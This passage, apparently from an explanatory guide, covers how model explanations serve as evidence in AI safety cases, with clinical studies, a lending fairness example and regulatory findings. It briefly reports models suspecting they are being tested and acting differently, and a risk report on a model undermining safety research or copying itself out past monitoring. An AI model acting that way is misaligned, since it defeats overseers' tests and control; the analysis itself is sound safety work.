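Anthropic's cards therefore contain the most detailed figures on unstated awareness and the most material for critics. A customer who compared providers by the number of worrying results in their documents would penalise the company that looked hardest. To compare providers, the hospital should ask each one how often the model suspects a test, what counts as suspicion, which snapshot was examined, and how the model's behaviour changed when the suspicion was removed. It can also do what peralice did and run its allergy check twice, with and without a sentence saying that the notes are part of an evaluation.

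## Using explanations as evidence that a model is safe

Some developers use explanations of a model's outputs and findings about its internals to argue that the model is safe enough to release. They usually do this in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and carmakers, hospitals and managers of high-rise buildings have since adopted them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks.

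### Claims, evidence and reasons for doubt

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard parts of a safety case. A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the tool reports drug doses correctly". *Evidence* is a test result or other fact that people can trust. An *argument* is the reason the evidence supports the claim, and writers often leave it out. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published framework that places evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument to connect the two.

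A *defeater* is a reason for doubt that, if true, would break the argument. For the claim about doses, one defeater is that staff may have tested only short notes, and another is that the provider may have changed the model since the test. A good safety case lists its defeaters and, for each one, either gives evidence against it or states that the doubt remains.

An explanation can enter a safety case in three ways, and each needs a different kind of proof.

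| Use of the explanation | What the developer has to show | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a fault | A direct test confirms the fault | A model in which nobody found a fault has none |
| Supporting a claim about how the model works | The explanation holds in the cases that matter for safety, including rare ones | The model will work the same way on new kinds of input |
| Helping a person catch errors | People reject more wrong outputs with the explanation than without it | The explanation is faithful |

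Explanations require the least proof when they are used to find faults, because a false lead only wastes an engineer's time. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes adding summaries of SHAP values to the hazard log, the list of possible dangers that England's health service requires for its software. This is a sensible place for them, since staff have to investigate everything in the log anyway. Gigiu would also use explanations of single cases to verify that a model's reasoning matches clinical expectations. That is riskier, because an explanation that matches expectations may be plausible but inaccurate. Gigiu illustrates the framework with a simulated sepsis warning system and has not tried it in a hospital.

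A claim about how the model works needs much more support. *Every Explanation Is a Simplification*, from the newsletter Burden of Proof, recommends asking what the explanation method leaves out, when the simplification is reliable, what would make it unreliable, and what evidence shows it is reliable now. Its example is attention weights, which show how strongly a language model draws on each part of its input. In a 2022 study by Liu and colleagues, 28% to 48% of the most heavily weighted features influenced the output in the opposite direction from what a reader would assume.

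### Ten harmful outputs in 10,000

Suppose the hospital argues that its summary tool reports doses safely because it copies each dose from the latest prescription. Staff test this explanation on 10,000 sets of notes. The tool's behaviour matches the explanation in 9,800 of them, so the explanation is 98% faithful. But in 10 summaries, the tool gives a dose high enough to harm the patient.

All ten harmful doses must be among the 200 mismatches if the prescriptions are correct, because a tool that copied a correct prescription would not produce a harmful dose. The explanation is accurate for 98% of the notes but wrong for all ten that the hospital is worried about.

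The hospital would need at least 99.91% faithfulness, or no more than nine mismatches, to guarantee that an explanation covers even one of the ten harmful cases. A 99.95% faithful explanation would have five mismatches, so it could still miss half of the harmful cases.

An explanation is a simplification, and it tends to leave out unusual cases, such as a patient whose dose doctors have changed twice in one day. Harm is also more likely in unusual cases, so the 200 mismatches could include all ten harmful cases, even though the chance of that would be about one in 10¹⁷ if the mismatches were scattered at random.

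An explanation with no content can score highly. If the score counts only whether a dose was harmful, the explanation "the tool never gives a harmful dose" matches the tool's behaviour on 9,990 of the 10,000 notes, or 99.9%.

Staff should therefore measure faithfulness separately on the harmful cases, but ten are too few. By the earlier calculation for tests with no failures, an explanation that was right about all ten could still be wrong about 26% of such cases. Staff could write more notes designed to confuse the tool, but these might not resemble the notes that wards produce. A better solution is to have ordinary software insert the dose directly from the prescription. The explanation would then describe a few lines of code that anyone on the hospital's technical staff could read.

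### Clinicians and a biased model

Many safety arguments rely on a person to catch the model's mistakes, and explanations are supposed to help. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether they do, in a randomised experiment with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

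Each clinician first diagnosed two cases alone. They then saw six cases with a model's predictions, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. For example, one biased model rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap showing which areas of the X-ray the model had used.

| What clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
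|---|---|
| Accurate model, no explanation | +2.9 points |
| Accurate model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps showed the problem. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* includes an X-ray on which the biased model highlighted bones, whose density reflects age, instead of the lungs. Even with this heatmap, some clinicians wrongly diagnosed the patient with pneumonia.

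Jabbour and colleagues concluded that the explanations did not mitigate the harm, but their data are a little less definite. With the biased model, the heatmaps improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 2.7 to a gain of 7.2. The heatmaps might therefore have recovered over half of the lost accuracy, or reduced accuracy slightly further. Either way, a safety case can't cite them as reliable protection against a biased model. The experiment used written cases and one style of explanation, so other explanations might do better.

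Heatmaps may add little even when the model is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The increase from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

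### Following good advice and bad advice

An explanation can raise average accuracy without making people better at spotting errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable. Each person judged 16 listings with advice from GPT-5.1, and some also saw a written explanation of the advice. According to three car experts, the advice was correct for 75% of the listings.

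With explanations, people followed 74.6% of the AI's correct advice, up from 69.9% without them. They overrode 37.7% of its wrong advice, down from 40.0%, a change that could easily be chance. Overall accuracy rose by two to four percentage points because people agreed more often with the AI, which was usually right. Even the most accurate group was right only 66.9% of the time, so its members would have done better by always following the AI.

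Mishra and colleagues also tried showing separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and its specifications. People then followed correct advice more often (74.7% instead of 69.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.8% instead of 41.9%). If these two effects stayed the same for a less accurate AI that was right a fraction *p* of the time, the gain and the loss would balance when

4.9 × *p* = 6.1 × (1 − *p*), or *p* ≈ 0.55.

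Below 55% accuracy, the extra information would do harm. A model that is accurate on average can fall below that level for a small group of patients or borrowers, and a safety case depends most on human intervention for those people.

Wrong advice can also be worse than no advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, people who saw an AI's wrong suggestions made more mistakes than a control group that didn't see them. Experience helped somewhat. When participants saw only the AI's verdict, tutors made mistakes on 66% of the questions it got wrong, compared with 76% for people recruited online.

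Some results are more encouraging. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* reports that lay readers of radiology reports sometimes corrected a wrong answer after seeing an explanation of a wrong AI prediction. The researchers think the explanations made people reflect on their own judgement. Earlier research summarised in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) found that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make it easier to check the advice than to trust it. Clickable sources made people more likely to accept correct suggestions and less likely to accept wrong ones. This supports the hospital's choice to link each statement in a summary to the note behind it, so that doctors can check it.

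The hospital should still measure whether the links help. Staff could plant omissions in practice drafts and give only some doctors the links. In the earlier example, doctors caught only about 40% of missing allergies. If the links raised that rate to 60%, the hospital would need about 95 planted omissions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

### Predicting a model from its explanations

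Researchers can also test an explanation by checking whether people can use it to predict the model's decisions. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 graduates a series of jagged curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. Curves in one class contained a particular peak and curves in the other a particular valley, hidden among random bumps of similar size. A heatmap highlighted the part of the curve that had determined the class. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's decisions on 20 more without feedback.

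The researchers had invented both the data and the AI, so they could control how much of the highlighted area was correct:

| Correct share of the highlighted area | Predictions that were right (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

When the explanations were fully correct, some people predicted very well while others did little better than guessing, and only 14 of the 51 participants could describe the pattern that the AI used. When the explanations were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 75% of the predictions right. People's ratings of the explanations matched their performance only when the explanations were fully correct, so a satisfaction survey would be least informative about bad explanations. The correctness percentages measure overlap with a known region of a curve, so they don't set a minimum acceptable score for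 SHAP or LIME.

Researchers often use language models as cheap substitutes for people in such tests. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the substitute can predict the other model's behaviour without using the explanation. If it does, its success isn't evidence that the explanation would help a person. A more reliable test compares predictions made before and after seeing the explanation and includes human participants, as in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026).

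### What the UK regulator found

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has explored these problems in its AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and the regulator test medical AI together. One of the four products that completed the pilot was OncoFlow, which matches cancer patients' records to treatment guidelines. Its developers used SHAP and LIME to see which clinical details influenced the outputs, and had the model write out its reasoning, which made possible sources of error easier to trace.

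The developers also surveyed 16 clinicians. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), 75% called it extremely important to understand the AI's reasoning, and only one was comfortable accepting recommendations without any reasoning. The survey asked about preferences and did not test whether explanations help clinicians catch errors.

Another project in the pilot is a reason for caution about human checks. It monitored how often staff agreed with AI readings of chest X-rays at two sites. Agreement rose over time in Glasgow but stayed fairly stable in Leeds. The Glasgow readers were four trainees, who worked some sessions at night. Three of the four Leeds readers had over ten years' experience, and all four worked normal hours. The rise may reflect *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without thinking. But this was an interim analysis, and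 a single reader could have caused much of the trend.

Experts at a related workshop disagreed about how much explanation is useful, according to MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, which is not official policy. They feared that poor explanations would lead to blind trust, but some also warned that a little knowledge can make users overconfident. They noted that SHAP and LIME themselves need explaining. According to the pilot report, regulators already accept many medical devices that nobody can fully explain, including some in high-risk settings.

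The MHRA has since completed a second phase with seven technologies, including a clinical note-taking tool, according to its *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026).

### A safety case for the lender

Suppose the lender wants to claim that model 3.1 does not discriminate against applicants from a particular ethnic group. The postcode example showed why it first has to say what it means by "discriminate". A short safety case might have these steps:

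| Step in the argument | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not receive the applicant's ethnic group | List of inputs, tied to the hash of the model file | Another input reveals the group |
| No input serves as a substitute for the group | Attributions to find suspect inputs, then tests that change or remove them | The substitute is spread over several inputs |
| Borrowers who repay are equally likely to be refused in each group | Refusals on held-out loans, by group | Past lending decisions distorted the data |
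| A given score means the same risk in each group | Predicted and actual defaults, by group | Too few borrowers in one group |
| Loan officers do not add bias | Rate at which they overturn refusals, by group | Officers treat similar cases differently |
| All this remains true | Version record and repeated tests | Retraining, or branches in a new region |

Attributions support only the step about substitutes. If postcode has a large contribution, staff know to examine it. If no single input stands out, that is weak evidence that the model uses no substitute, because the experiments with planted shortcuts showed that attributions can easily miss one.

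The steps about refusals and risk need outcome tests. Suppose borrowers repaid 36,000 of the 40,000 held-out loans, and members of the group accounted for 3,600 of those. The model would have refused 12% of these members and 9% of the other borrowers who repaid. The pooled rate is 9.3%, so the standard error of the difference is

√(0.093 × 0.907 × (1/3,600 + 1/32,400)) ≈ 0.0051,

and *z* = 0.03 / 0.0051 ≈ 5.9. A gap this large is almost certainly not due to chance, and it defeats the lender's claim whatever the attributions look like. The lender might still argue that it has a legitimate reason for the difference, but that would be a new claim with its own evidence.

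A gap of zero would not be conclusive either, because the lender knows who repaid only among people it lent to. If it wrongly refused many reliable applicants from the group in the past, they are missing from the test. The lender could reduce this problem by approving a small random sample of applicants just above the refusal threshold and seeing who repays.

The two outcome tests can also conflict. If the groups default at different rates, an imperfect model generally can't both give scores the same meaning in each group and refuse reliable borrowers at the same rate. The lender should decide before testing which measure matters more and how large a gap it will tolerate.

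Lee and colleagues note that many AI safety arguments are comparative claims that a system is no worse than what it replaces. The lender could claim only that model 3.1 treats the group no worse than the old logistic regression did. This claim would be easier to support but would not help much if the old model discriminated too.

### Keeping the argument up to date

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, is a good example of how to maintain a long safety argument. It covers the risk that the model will act harmfully on its own initiative, for example by undermining safety research or copying itself out of the company's computers. Anthropic separately estimates how likely the model is to attempt this and how likely the company's monitoring and security are to stop it. In April 2026 it put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous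 models".

Explanations play a small part in this argument. Most of the evidence comes from behavioural tests, checks on training, experience with earlier models, and monitoring. Anthropic writes that it is "further reassured" about those earlier models by "the limited amount of white-box interpretability-based investigation" it has done. It also discusses some reasons to doubt the argument. For example, it gives less weight to experience with earlier models because Mythos Preview was a larger jump in capability than previous releases. It admits that it hasn't measured how well its checks on training tasks work, and that some problematic tasks got through.

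Anthropic published the report on 7 April and revised it three days later, with a changelog listing the sections it changed. In one section, Anthropic clarified that its testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not all of it. In two others, it limited certain statements about risk to failures like those already seen in Mythos Preview, instead of all future alignment failures. These changes narrow the report's claims, and a reader who had relied on the first version could use the changelog to find them.

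The report also describes observations that could change its assessment. Naming them in advance makes bad news harder to explain away. In September, after the incidents described earlier, Anthropic raised its risk estimate for later models. The lender could also write down in advance what gap in refusal rates would make it withdraw model 3.1.

Outsiders can check only part of Anthropic's argument because the company redacted text that might help attackers or reveal trade secrets. Its internal stress-testing team can read the full version, and Anthropic says some external reviewers will also read it.

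### How much understanding a safety decision needs

People disagree about whether the people who approve a model need to understand it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that they should have to prove that they do. According to the paper, a good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, but time pressure and AI-written documents have weakened that connection, so a company can now have a coherent safety case that nobody in charge understands.

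Under their proposal, whoever approves a system would sign a statement about their understanding of the decision, how they framed it, the system in its setting, and the safety argument. They would have to show that they can explain, reason about, make predictions from, challenge and revise each of these, and they would also list what they don't understand. At the lender, an assessor could ask the head of credit models to predict how refusal rates will change when a branch opens in a new region. Approvers need to understand the whole decision, but not every computation in the model. Simplifications are allowed if they are "true enough" for the decision. The hospital's account of how its tool copies doses might be true enough to estimate how often staff will have to correct a summary, but not to rule out a fatal dose.

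The statement could become a formality, and a person can thoroughly understand an argument that is wrong. Barrett and colleagues worked through the method for a fictional robotics company and for the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but they haven't yet tried its tests on decision-makers. Their best reply to these objections is that a failed test would at least reveal when someone had signed the statement without understanding the argument.

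Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that interpretability is unlikely to detect deceptive AI reliably on its own but is worth using as one imperfect layer of protection among several. Anthropic treats it in much the same way in its risk report. But an extra layer helps less if it tends to miss the same faults as the others. Two checks that each miss 10% of faults will together miss 1% if their failures are unrelated, but 10% if they miss exactly the same faults. Developers can estimate the overlap by planting faults in test models and counting how many get past both checks, although real faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

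Others think that behavioural testing is enough. Academics at the MHRA's workshop had met users who were content to adopt AI based on its performance alone. The argument is strongest for claims like the lender's, which are mostly about outcomes that staff can count. Feakins and colleagues object that engineers don't consider an aircraft safe just because it didn't crash in tests, but also rely on careful decisions throughout its design. Tests can miss rare harms and new conditions, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

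Current explanations don't fill these gaps either, as the ten harmful doses show. That is a good reason not to accept an explanation in place of a test, but it doesn't make the tests sufficient. For rare and serious harms, a developer also needs to limit what the system can do and monitor it in use. For common outcomes in stable conditions, tests can provide most of the evidence needed. A lender with enough data on every group could show that its refusals are fair without explaining the model, though it would still owe each refused applicant an explanation.
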